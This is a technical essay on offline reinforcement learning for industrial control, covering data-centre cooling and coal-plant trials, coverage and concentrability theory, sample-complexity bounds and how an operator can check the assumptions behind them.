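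Google and DeepMind, working with the building-controls company Trane, reported savings of about 9% and 13% from live experiments at two commercial sites. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) list evaluation, learning from offline data and staying within constraints among the difficulties. In more recent work on plant control, *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) mentions explicit constraints, the removal of some actions from the policy's choices, and physics-based checks as safeguards. Such a check could reject a model that predicts warmer air when a cold-water valve opens further. Too few studies measure savings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers who build predictive models rarely connect the models' accuracy to the energy actually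 saved.

### Coal-fired power plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system that advises operators at four coal-fired power plants in China. The system learned from one to two years of logs covering more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. The researchers condensed the controls into 30 to 50 actions. Older logs were less useful because the equipment had changed.

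A screen shows the policy's recommended settings beside the plant's current ones, with colours marking large differences, and a person decides what to change. Tests at two of the plants lasted an hour or two each. Combustion efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value, with the largest rise from 93.34 to 93.99%.

This is much weaker evidence than that from the cooling study. There was no parallel or randomised comparison, and the operators may have paid more attention during a test. Reporting the largest rise also favours the new policy. If the efficiency reading fluctuated independently by about 0.2 points from minute to minute, the highest of 60 readings would on average be almost 0.5 points above the mean even with no change in control. But other measurements support a real improvement. In one test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, and in another,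 the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38%.

If the efficiency gain is real and lasts, it is worth far more than the cooling savings. The researchers estimate that raising a 600-megawatt unit's efficiency by half a percentage point saves over 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. At an assumed $100 a tonne, that is over $400,000, compared with $11,000 for cutting the two server rooms' cooling energy by about 20%. The percentage gain alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to switch.

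The safeguards again came from engineering. The learned simulator follows the plant's three stages of grinding coal, burning it and circulating steam. Training discarded simulated steps where a small change in the input greatly changed the prediction, and reduced the reward for steps unlike any in the logs. A separate critic estimated violations of the limits on load, pressure and temperature. None of this proves that the policy is at least as good as the operators, who remained the final safeguard.

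### Ordering teaching material

Education research offers many more controlled comparisons, including many failures. By the end of 2018, researchers had tested learned policies for ordering exercises, examples or vocabulary on real students in about 40 experiments. Some policies learned only from earlier students' records, while others kept learning during use. In 21 experiments, a learned policy clearly beat every baseline. In four it helped only weaker students, in another four it beat some baselines but not others, and in ten there was no significant difference. In one experiment, a baseline beat the learned policy.

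The success rate depends heavily on what the learned policy was compared with. Of the 23 experiments with only weak baselines, such as a random order or another learned policy with no record of success, 17 (74%) found a benefit for at least some students. Of the 18 with stronger baselines, only seven (39%) did. The two groups of experiments also differ in other ways, and a random order is sometimes quite good, but the 39% figure is more relevant to a school that already has a sensible curriculum. Of the 15 classroom experiments, three found a clear advantage, and four more found one only for weaker students.

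Knowledge of the subject mattered here as well. On flashcard tasks, where psychologists have good models of how people forget, learned policies won in 11 of 14 experiments. For topics that build on each other, such as fractions, researchers lack a comparable theory, and no learned policy clearly beat all its baselines.

Some teams tested their policies on several models of student learning before trying them on students, and one used importance sampling to choose a policy for an educational game. These checks help, but they are not guarantees. In one trial with a fractions tutor, several models fitted to earlier data predicted that a new policy would beat the baseline, but students did about equally well under both. The researchers later identified that their models hadn't adequately accounted for the new students being quite different from the earlier ones or for the problems coming in a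 different order.

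## What must the data cover for an absolute guarantee?

A live trial can show that a new policy is good without any theorem, but an operator who wants the same assurance from the logs alone needs an absolute guarantee. No method in He's survey has an absolute guarantee that holds regardless of the data, and no future method can have one without further assumptions.

### Two environments with identical logs

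Suppose environments A and B each have one decision per run and returns between 0 and 100. In both, the old policy always took action 1, which earns 50. The environments differ only in what action 2 earns, which is 100 in A and 0 in B, and nobody has tried it.

1. The logs show only action 1, which behaves identically in A and B. Any particular set of logs is therefore equally likely in both.
2. A learner reads the logs and returns a policy that takes action 2 with some probability p. Since the logs carry no information about which environment produced them, neither does p.
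3. In A the best policy earns 100, so the learner's policy falls short by 50(1 − p). In B the best policy earns 50, and the shortfall is 50p.
4. The two shortfalls add up to 50, so at least one of them is 25 or more, whatever p is.

So every possible set of logs leads to a shortfall of at least 25 points in A or in B. The chances of such a shortfall in A and in B add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. No method can therefore guarantee coming within 24 points of the optimum in both environments with 95% confidence, no matter how large the logs are.

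A numerical floor can fail in the same way, even if some policy would meet it. Suppose the logged action earns 40 and, of two untried actions, one earns 60 and the other 0, but the data don't show which. Always choosing the better untried action would meet a contractual floor of 55. But the logged action earns only 40, and choosing evenly between the untried actions earns 30 on average. Favouring one of them could earn even less, so 40 is the highest floor the learner can guarantee.

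The guarantee of 40 is still absolute. With enough logs of that action, it holds (up to a small statistical error) whatever policy the operator is running now. Logs can support the same kind of guarantee for any policy whose states and actions appear in them often enough.

### Whose actions the logs must contain

How often is enough depends on the concentrability coefficient, which in symbols is

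C(π) = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of d(s,a) / μ(s,a)

Here μ(s,a) is the share of logged steps that show action a in state s, and d(s,a) is the share of steps on which policy π would take that action in that state, with later steps discounted. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so the coefficient is never below 1. Theorems differ in which policies must have a small coefficient.

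| The data cover | What a theorem can then promise |
|---|---|
| Every policy in the class | A return close to the best in the class, even without pessimism |
| The optimal policy | A return close to the optimum, if the method is pessimistic |
| One named policy | A return close to that policy's or higher, and so a numerical floor if its return is known |

Covering every policy is very demanding because, for each state the plant can reach, some policy heads straight for it. Even if the logs were spread evenly over 1,000 states and 4 actions, each state-action pair would get only one step in 4,000. A policy that could reach one state and stay there would have a coefficient close to 4,000.

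*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows why good coverage of the best action isn't enough for a method without pessimism. In a version of its example, 900 of 1,000 logged decisions show the best action, which always earns 0.5. The other 100 show a hundred different actions once each, and these earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The best action's coefficient is about 1.1, which is nearly ideal. But around 25 of the other actions will have earned 1 on their only trial. A method that picks the action with the highest average will choose one of them and earn 0.25 in the long run.

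The paper's remedy is to subtract √(ln(2A/δ)/(2n)) from the average of an action with n samples, where A is the number of actions and δ is the failure probability. At δ = 0.05, the best action then scores 0.43 and the lucky ones score −1.04. With this penalty, covering the best action is enough, even if the data contain few samples of the others.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) distinguishes two sources of error. Spurious correlation arises when rarely tried actions look good by chance, and pessimism removes it. The paper proves that no method can remove the other source, intrinsic uncertainty, which arises when the logs lack data on what the optimal policy would do. The paper's own theorem assumes no minimum coverage, but its error term grows when the logs contain little data on the situations the optimal policy would reach. With poor coverage,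 the guarantee still holds but is too loose to be useful.

The theorem also allows whoever collects the data to choose actions in any way, even in response to earlier results, so it still holds if an engineer retunes the controller in June. But the outcomes of a given recorded state and action must follow the same rules throughout, so the theorem doesn't cover systems with hidden influences or ageing equipment.

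Improving on the old policy can still be possible when the coefficient for the optimal policy is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* states that consistent policy improvement is impossible in this case without further assumptions, which is too strong if "improvement" means doing better than the old policy. If the logs contain many examples of actions that earn 50 and 60, and an untried action earns 100, a learner can safely move from 50 to 60 but can't guarantee a result near 100.

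### Ten deviations in a row

A coefficient can be finite and still be far too large. Suppose a better plan departs from normal practice at ten successive steps, and the old policy makes each departure 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Successive departures | Share of runs that contain them all | Runs per complete example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
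| 5 | 0.00003% | 3.2 million |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | about 10 trillion |

At one run a day, a complete example of the ten-step plan would turn up about once in 28 billion years.

The learner doesn't always need a complete example of the plan. Jiang and Xie distinguish coverage of whole trajectories, which importance sampling requires, from coverage of single states and actions, which is enough for methods that use the Markov property. If the old policy visits the plan's states as often as the plan does and takes the right action in each 5% of the time, the coefficient is 20, and the learner can assemble the plan from pieces of different runs. But if each departure leads to a state that can be reached only through the previous departures, the coefficient is 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. Running a server room steadily a few degrees warmer could be a plan of this second type if the old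 controller always cools the room before it gets that warm.

Choosing the data-collection policy more cleverly helps less than one might hope. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many runs a learner needs if someone picks the best possible logging policy in advance, without knowing the environment. In the worst case, the answer is of order

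A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

where A is the number of actions, S the number of states, H the length of a run and ε the permitted distance from the optimum. With 4 actions, 10 steps and at least 11 states, the numerator is already about a million. Starting from a nearly optimal policy doesn't remove the exponential growth. The problem becomes tractable if either the run or the list of states is short, or if the collector can adapt to earlier results.

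Xiao and colleagues also point out that many other theorems state the data requirement as a modest multiple of the concentrability coefficient. That amount of data looks manageable, but the theorems give no method for obtaining logs with a small coefficient.

### Pessimistic value iteration

A method known as VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds) turns coverage of the optimal policy into a guarantee. It works on problems with a finite list of states:

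1. Count the visits to each state-action pair and estimate the probabilities of the next states from the observed frequencies.
2. Set the value V of every state to zero.
3. For each pair, compute Q(s,a) = reward + γ × (average V of the next state, under the estimated probabilities) − b(s,a), replacing negative results with zero. The penalty b(s,a) shrinks as the number of visits grows.
4. Set V(s) to the highest Q in that state, and repeat step 3 until the values settle.
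5. In each state, take the action with the highest Q.

The repetition passes penalties back to earlier steps in the plan. Suppose the plant has tried an action 10,000 times and it always leads to the same state, but the logs contain only 25 examples of any action from that state. The action's own penalty is small, but the large penalties in the next state also lower its value. The method therefore avoids even well-recorded actions when they lead to states with little data.

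Rashidinejad and colleagues' proof begins with penalties large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each one exceeds the estimation error for its pair. Two results follow. The computed value of a state never exceeds the true return of the chosen policy from that state. And for any policy π, apart from a small term for stopping after finitely many rounds,

J(π) − J(new) ≤ 2 × (the sum of discounted penalties that π would meet along its way)

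The penalties on the right-hand side are those along π's path, not the new policy's, so the data need to cover only π, which can be any policy, including the optimal one.

The first result gives the operator an absolute floor. If the computed value, averaged over starting states, is 57, the new policy returns at least 57 with probability 1 − δ, so a contract that requires 55 would be met with at least that probability. The floor depends on the data, so the operator can't know whether it will reach 55 until the method has run. A useful floor also requires a great deal of data. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty used in the proof for a state-action pair with 10,000 visits is about twice the largest possible return, so the floor would be zero.

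### How much data is enough

The required sample size follows from the second result. If π spends a share d of its time on a state-action pair, the N logged steps contain at least about N·d/C examples of that pair, so the penalty there is at most proportional to √(C/(N·d)). An optimal policy needs only one action per state, so at most S pairs matter, and the average penalty over π's time is at most proportional to √(S·C/N). Each penalty also scales with the range of returns, 1/(1−γ), and the penalties add up over about 1/(1−γ) steps. Setting the total to ε and solving for N gives a sample size proportional to S·C / ((1−γ)⁴ε²).

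Rashidinejad and colleagues' version needs one more factor of 1/(1−γ), because it divides the logs into separate batches for successive rounds. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reuse all the data in every round. They also make the penalty depend on how much the value of the next state varies, so a pair whose possible next states are all about equally good gets a smaller one. Together these changes reduce the requirement to the order of

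N = S·C / ((1−γ)³ε²)

where N is the number of logged transitions, S the number of states, C the optimal policy's concentrability coefficient, γ the discount factor and ε the permitted gap to the optimal return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The number of actions doesn't appear directly, though logs spread evenly over more actions have a larger C. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms.

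For 1,000 states, a coefficient of 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 5 on the scale from 0 to 100,

N = 1,000 × 10 / (0.01³ × 5²) = 400 million

before constants and logarithms. At one record every five minutes, that is about 3,800 years of logs. The earlier rate would give 4 trillion. Halving the error quadruples the requirement, and a coefficient of 1,000 instead of 10 raises it to 40 billion.

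The constants matter far more than these adjustments. Li and colleagues give about 3 million as a value that is certainly large enough. With that constant and the logarithm included, the example needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ transitions for 95% confidence. Their lower bound has a constant of 1/25,088 and applies only to errors up to about 2.4 at this discount factor, so it doesn't cover the example. For an error of 2, it shows that with fewer than about 100,000 transitions, roughly a year of five-minute records, for every method there is some environment where it misses the target at least one time in eight. The proven bounds put the requirement for that error between 10⁵ and 10¹⁸ transitions. The theory is "optimal" about how the requirement grows with S, C and the horizon, but an operator can't use it to decide whether 20 months of logs are enough.

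The theorem's coefficient is slightly looser than C because it caps d(s,a), the share of time the optimal policy spends on a state-action pair, at 1/S. A state where the policy spends most of its time therefore doesn't need most of the data. If the policy spends 90% of its time in one of 1,000 states, and 1% of the logs show the right action there, the ordinary ratio is 90 but the clipped one is 0.1. The theorem also assumes a known reward function and independently drawn transitions, whereas a plant's records are sequential.

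### When learning beats imitation

Behaviour cloning needs no rewards and no penalties, so an operator should ask when offline learning does better with the same logs. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two on problems where the total discounted reward of any run is at most 1, as when a robot either succeeds or fails. Writing H for the horizon 1/(1−γ), and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the shortfall from the optimal policy by

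cloning: (C − 1)·H/2 + S·H/N

pessimistic learning: √(C·S·H/N) + C·S·H/N

If the optimal policy produced the logs, C is 1 and the first term of the cloning bound is zero. The bound then shrinks as 1/N, so ten times the data cuts it to a tenth. The bound for offline reinforcement learning needs about a hundred times the data for the same reduction. Kumar and colleagues prove that at C = 1 no method can achieve a worst-case error of lower order than S·H/N. The remaining error comes from states missing from the logs, for which neither method has data.

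If C is above 1, the first term for cloning never shrinks, because a clone also copies the mistakes. The table uses 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 and C = 1.001.

| Logged steps | Bound for cloning | Bound for pessimistic learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 10 million | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| 1 billion | 0.050 | 0.010 |

The bounds cross at about 40 million steps. Both are upper bounds, so the crossing doesn't prove that the clone does worse beyond that point. But the permanent term can reflect a real shortfall. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct problems with one decision per run where copying the most common action in each state leaves a shortfall of at least C − 1, however large the logs are.

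Kumar and colleagues identify two further situations that favour learning. In the first, only a few states are critical. For example, a robot can approach an object by many routes but has to grasp it precisely. The learner can use rewards to find that most actions are good enough on the approach, whereas a clone is trained to reproduce the expert's exact choices. The formal result requires an average of about one critical state per horizon. It also assumes that the data contain a minimum number of examples of every action in every state, which is far more than is needed to cover the optimal policy.

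In the second, the logs come from an expert that sometimes errs, so they include what happens after a mistake and how to recover. If the logs sufficiently cover the states the optimal policy visits often, the bound on the shortfall grows with √H instead of H. Kumar and colleagues conclude that, on long tasks, learning from noisy data can beat cloning from the same amount of perfect data. But no policy can lose more than 1 here, so a bound of order √H can be used to compare growth rates but doesn't guarantee performance.

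The experiments are more persuasive on this point. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL and a clone on expert data for 11 tasks, then tuned CQL using only the logs. The table shows success rates or scores, in per cent, for some of these tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Task, expert data | Clone | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
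| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot arm, grasp from a drawer | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Robot arm, close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Robot hand, door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |

Untuned CQL beat the clone on one of the 11 tasks, and tuned CQL beat it on eight, although several of those eight margins were within the run-to-run variation. The clearest gains were on the robot arm. With data from a noisy expert instead, CQL's success rates on three robot-arm tasks rose to 86–92%, while the clone trained on the same amount of clean expert data reached 15–33%. The comparison favored the clones, because the researchers reported the best version from any stage of their training.

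But a clone that succeeds 17% of the time has probably copied its expert badly, so a learned policy that succeeds 50% of the time could still be worse than the expert.

### Narrow logs from a good controller

Beating the clone matters less to an operator who still has the original controller. For example, a change in starting conditions can push C above 1 and favour learning over cloning, but the original controller still has a rule for the new conditions.

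Suppose the logs come from a controller that always takes the same action in the same state, and the optimal policy starts from the same states. If the optimal policy has a finite coefficient in the coverage theorems, every action it takes in the states it visits must appear in the logs. It therefore acts exactly as the controller does and earns the same return, so the controller is already optimal. If the controller isn't optimal, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The same argument applies to any named policy, so a comparator guarantee from such logs can't ensure a return higher than the controller's own.

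Random actions change this, but companies seldom let a good controller take them. Xiao and colleagues add that benchmark logs from noisy, nearly optimal policies suit pessimistic methods in particular. In such logs, good actions are common and bad ones are rare.

An operator can also create the missing coverage on purpose. Trying one alternative setting 5% of the time gives a coefficient of about 20 for a plan that makes only that change. If each run involves one decision and the alternative is 10 points worse, the experiment lowers the average return by half a point while it lasts. For a plan with ten successive departures, the operator could make the first one deliberately, try the second 5% of the time from there, and continue in stages. Seeing each departure once then takes about 20 runs per stage, or 200 in all, instead of 10 trillion. However, the plant has to run incomplete versions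 of the plan, some of which may be worse than the old policy, and someone has to approve each stage.

Without such experiments, any gain beyond what the logs cover requires knowledge of how untried actions relate to tried ones. The physics built into Zhan and colleagues' cooling model presumably provided that knowledge for fan speeds that were rare in the logs.

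## What else must be assumed in large problems, and can it be checked?

The sample sizes required in the previous section grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for a real plant. Even if each of the 80 or so sensors in a cooling room reported only "high" or "low", there would be 2⁸⁰ possible states, or about 10²⁴, but 20 months of logs contain only about 180,000 records. The logs miss almost every state the plant could reach, so the learner has to apply what it learns from the logged states to the rest.

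It does this by searching a restricted class of functions or models, such as all linear functions of the readings. The logarithm of the class's size then replaces the number of states in the theorems. A class of a million candidates contributes a factor of about 14, and a class of a trillion about 28. But the guarantee now depends on the class being suitable, which usually means one of two things.

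### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Realizability means that the class contains the function the learner is looking for, such as the optimal value function. In supervised learning, realizability and enough data are sufficient. Reinforcement learning often needs more, because it fits values to targets that contain other estimated values. The Bellman update of a function f is

(Tf)(s,a) = expected reward + γ × expected value of f at the next state

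where the value at the next state uses the action of the policy under evaluation or, when the learner seeks the optimal policy, the best action. A class is Bellman complete if updating any function in it always gives another function in it.

Suppose state A always leads to state B, B always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is 0. A learner considers only functions that give B twice the value of A, so every candidate has the form (θ, 2θ). This class is realizable because θ = 0 gives the true values. It isn't complete, because with γ = 0.99, updating (1, 2) gives 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 in both states, and no candidate has equal non-zero values.

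If the logs contain both states equally often, fitted Q evaluation replaces this target with the nearest candidate, (1.188, 2.376). Each further round multiplies the estimate by 1.188, so after 50 rounds the estimated value of A is about 5,500 instead of 0. Jiang and Xie present a similar 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which the method diverges despite infinite data, exact fitting and a realizable class. Such divergence may be one reason the estimates in the NeoRL selection test exploded.

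Adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can destroy completeness, as *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) points out. In the example, a class containing only the zero function is complete, but adding the function (1, 2) makes it incomplete. A bigger neural network is therefore not automatically safer.

### Good coverage and a correct class can still be too little

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and good coverage alone are not enough. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In their construction, the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. Any method still needs a number of logged steps that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

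The environment has one real decision, at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99 and returns from 0 to 100, action 1 is known to be worth about 37. Action 2 leads at random to one of a hidden group of intermediate states. From there the run ends either in X, which pays 1 at every step, or in Y, which pays nothing. The logs also contain intermediate states outside the group, which no policy can reach. These lead to Y or to a third end state, Z, whose reward the logs never show. The learner has to distinguish two cases:

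| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate states that belong to the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a state in the group leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a state outside the group leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Value of action 2 | 24.5 | 49 |
| Better action | 1 | 2 |
| Logged steps from intermediate states that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged steps from intermediate states that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

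The last two rows are the same in both cases, so counting outcomes doesn't help. To work out which intermediate states belong to the group, the learner would need logs in which the same states appear repeatedly, and with enough states hardly any appear twice. With the constants in the proof and 2⁸⁰ states, any method with fewer than about 5 million logged steps loses at least 3 points on average in some environment of this kind. At one record every five minutes, that is about 50 years of logs. An operator who could experiment could identify the better action with over 99% reliability by trying action 2 about a hundred times, however many states there are.

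It would be odd to assume that a plant's logs are full of states the plant can't reach, so Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data collected by running actual policies. The number of samples needed is then either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the concentrability coefficient or the horizon. Their first bound also applies to estimating the return of a single policy, so off-policy evaluation doesn't avoid the problem.

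A real plant is probably much easier than this, because similar temperatures tend to have similar effects, whereas the hidden group follows no pattern. But this similarity is a further assumption about the plant, and the theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary.

Keeping the logged steps in order, as whole runs, can also help. Both theorems treat the data as separate steps. With whole runs, the first construction becomes easy because the learner can follow the runs that began with action 2 and see how they ended. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) proves that whole runs are enough if the data cover every policy and every policy's value is a linear function of known features. But Che lists a negative result for whole runs, by Jia and colleagues, when the logs cover a single policy and the class is realizable only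 for that policy.

### Combinations that are enough

Methods such as CQL estimate the optimal value function from logs that cover only part of what the plant could do. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that this can fail even when the function class is realizable and complete and the logs cover the optimal policy.

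In their example, the first decision leads to one of two places. In one, the action in the logs collects the full reward. In the other, an equal reward is available, but only from one of two untried actions. The optimal values of the two first decisions differ by a small gap Δ. A learner can estimate both values accurately and still choose the branch where it doesn't know how to collect the reward. Avoiding this takes at least on the order of min(√S, 1/Δ²)/ε samples, where S is the number of states and ε the permitted shortfall. With enough states, the minimum is 1/Δ², which is 100 for a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.01.

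One remedy is to assume a clear gap between the best and second-best action in every state. This assumption rarely holds for continuous controls, since a fan speed of 60.1% is almost as good as 60%. Liu and colleagues also prove results under a curvature condition designed for continuous actions, and for a modified goal that subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy. They prove the first guarantee for CQL that extends beyond problems with a small list of states.

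The table lists the main combinations. "Near-optimal" means the shortfall from the optimal policy shrinks towards zero as the logs grow, at a rate that doesn't depend directly on the number of states.

| What the class must satisfy | What the logs must cover | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains every policy's value function | Every policy | None, from separate steps | Foster and colleagues |
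| The same, with values linear in known features | Every policy, in whole runs | Near-optimal | Tkachuk and Weisz |
| Contains the optimal value function, in an environment without randomness | Every policy | Near-optimal | Foster and colleagues |
| Complete for every policy | Every policy | Close to the best policy in the class | Jiang and Xie |
| Contains every policy's value function and is complete for the comparator | The comparator | Close to the comparator or better | Jiang and Xie |
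| Contains the true model of the environment | The comparator | Close to the comparator or better | Jiang and Xie |
| Contains the optimal value function, with a second class containing the optimal policy's visit ratios | The optimal policy | Near-optimal, with data growing as 1/ε⁶ | Jiang and Xie |
| Contains the optimal value function | Every possible next state, even after unreachable steps | Near-optimal | Foster and colleagues |
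| Contains the optimal value function and is complete | The optimal policy | None | Liu and colleagues |
| The same, with a clear gap between actions | The optimal policy | Near-optimal | Liu and colleagues |

The visit ratios in the seventh row compare how often the optimal policy visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the logs. Halving the error takes 64 times as much data at the rate of 1/ε⁶, compared with four times at the usual rate of 1/ε².

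### Which assumptions can an operator check?

Coverage of a named policy is the easiest assumption to check, though only in part. The operator can count how many records contain the action that the policy would take in each logged state. But the logs don't directly show how often the policy would visit those states, because that depends on how the plant responds. Jiang and Xie call the coverage coefficient "generally inaccessible" for this reason. A learned model can provide an estimate, but it is least reliable in the unfamiliar states where coverage matters most.

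The function class can also make coverage look better than it is. For linear functions, Jiang and Xie give a coefficient that measures whether the logs vary in the direction that the policy needs:

coefficient ≤ φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄

where φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the logs. Suppose returns depend on fan speed in a straight line, and the logged speeds lie between 76 and 84%, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 2. For a policy that always uses 70%, the bound is 1 + 10²/2² = 26. The ordinary coefficient is infinite, because the logs contain no record at 70%. The finite figure comes entirely from assuming that the line continues beyond the data.

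An operator can use held-out records to show that a straight line fits badly between 76 and 84%, but not to show that it holds at 70%. Realizability can therefore be refuted only where there are data. The operator can also compare the deployed policy's predicted returns with its logged returns, but can't do the same for the optimal value function, because nobody has knowingly run the optimal policy.

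The operator can run a similar one-sided test for completeness by updating one fitted function and checking whether a much richer class predicts the resulting targets better on held-out data. In the example with states A and B, the restricted class misses the target of 1.98 by about 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, while an unrestricted function fits it exactly. A large difference shows that the class isn't complete, but a small one doesn't show that it is, because the test covers only one function's update and only states in the logs.

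The logs alone can't confirm coverage of the optimal policy, as the argument with two environments showed.

### What randomising 1% of decisions buys

Jiang and Xie note that systems that make separate, single decisions often include a little deliberate randomness so that their logs can be used for later evaluation. Engineers can do the same at a plant, within limits they consider safe. They should also record the probability of each random choice for use in importance sampling.

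A plant that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so randomising 1% of them gives 1,051 trials. In the earlier example with 25 states and 4 actions, a deterministic controller that uses one action in each state leaves 75 state-action pairs untried. If the states are equally common, each untried pair gets 14 trials a year.

Without randomisation, SPIBB would have returned this controller unchanged however long it ran. With 1% of decisions randomised, the pairs reach 5 visits each in about four months and 20 in about 17 months. Thresholds of this size worked well in experiments, but the best known theorem requires about 13 million visits per pair for its guarantee, which would take more than 900,000 years.

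The cost can be small. Alternatives that are 10 points worse would lower the return by 0.1 points, which is $100 a year in the invented cooling plant, or up to $1,200 if each trial's effects lasted a full hour. These averages leave out rare disasters, so the safe limits matter more than the percentage.

Single-step trials provide little evidence about plans that need several changes in a row, because two consecutive trials occur only about ten times a year and three in a row about once a decade. If the plant instead randomised whole hours, the same 1% would give 88 trials a year, each long enough for the room to start warming up. If outcomes vary between trials with a standard deviation of 10 points, 88 trials measure an average effect to within about 2 points, compared with 0.6 points for 1,051 five-minute trials. Randomising whole days would give three or four trials a year, with a margin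 of about 10 points.

### When old data don't help a short online phase

An operator could also let the new policy learn on the live system for a limited period, using the old logs as a head start. But the plant may have changed since the logs were recorded. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, propose guarding against this by keeping two estimates of the environment, one from the new data alone and one from the old and new data together, and planning only with models consistent with both.

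The guarantee concerns total regret, meaning the shortfalls from the optimal policy summed over all K online runs. Without old data, the bound grows in proportion to √K. The combined method's bound is never of a higher order than this, and it can be much lower if the old data are informative enough. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of a run, two conditions are sufficient for a lower bound:

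number of old runs × coverage > K

change in the environment < coverage / √K

Coverage measures how much we learn from the average old run about the least explored aspect of the environment. Old data are useless in any quantity if coverage is close to zero. Even with good coverage, they help over 1,000 online runs only if there are more than 1,000 old runs and the environment's parameters have changed by less than about 0.03. With a million old runs and a change of at most 0.001, the bound grows only as log K, where K is the number of online runs.

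The constants are again discouraging. Zhang and Sinclair illustrate the conditions with an example that has 1,000 online runs and 150 billion old ones, where they aim to lower the bound by less than 1%. In their simulations, old data helped considerably when the environment had changed little and did no harm when it had changed a lot. But the method needs an upper limit on how much the environment has changed as an input, and this limit can't be determined from old logs.

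Passing on a value function instead of the logs doesn't guarantee that online learning will need fewer runs either. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies a pretrained value function that is within a known error of the optimal one everywhere. If the operator wants a policy substantially more accurate than that error, the worst case needs on the order of H³d²/ε² online runs, the same order as learning from scratch. Here H is the length of a run, d is the number of features and ε is the permitted shortfall. For 10 steps, 5 features and a permitted shortfall of 0.5 out of 10, that is 100,000 runs, ignoring constant factors.

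Li and Zhang prove that pretraining helps if each pretrained value estimate is either exactly right or wrong by at least a fixed amount. This could roughly describe a robot that has learned some starting positions well and others not at all. The condition is an idealisation, because a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly right.

A short online phase can also reduce what the learner must be able to represent. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) let a learner run its own policy and ask an expert what it would have done in the states that follow. The learner must then be able to represent the expert's value function, but not necessarily its policy. They prove that this weaker assumption is not enough in general when the learner has only recorded demonstrations. If the deployed controller is a program, querying it takes almost no effort. The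 method aims only to match the controller, so it could be used to replace an obsolete system, but it gives no reason to expect better performance.

### Simulators and physical constraints

A trusted simulator removes some of the obstacles without experiments on the real plant. It can restart from the same state and action many times, so a learner can tell a wrong value estimate from chance. Foster and colleagues note that realizability for every policy and good coverage are enough if a learner can experiment from the states in the data, but not if it has only fixed logs. However, the simulator must be accurate for actions the old controller never took, and a simulator fitted only to that controller's logs has the same gaps as the logs.

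Physical laws can fill some of these gaps. Fan power grows with the cube of speed, so slowing the fans from 80% to 60% cuts their power by about 58%, even if the logs contain no record at 60%. If airflow is proportional to fan speed, the air has to warm by a third more to carry away the same heat, say 12°C instead of 9°C. These two calculations rule out many models that fit the logs. They don't show whether hot air would leak back into the cold aisle at the lower airflow, because that depends on the layout of the room. A supervised trial of an hour or two at 60% could test this.
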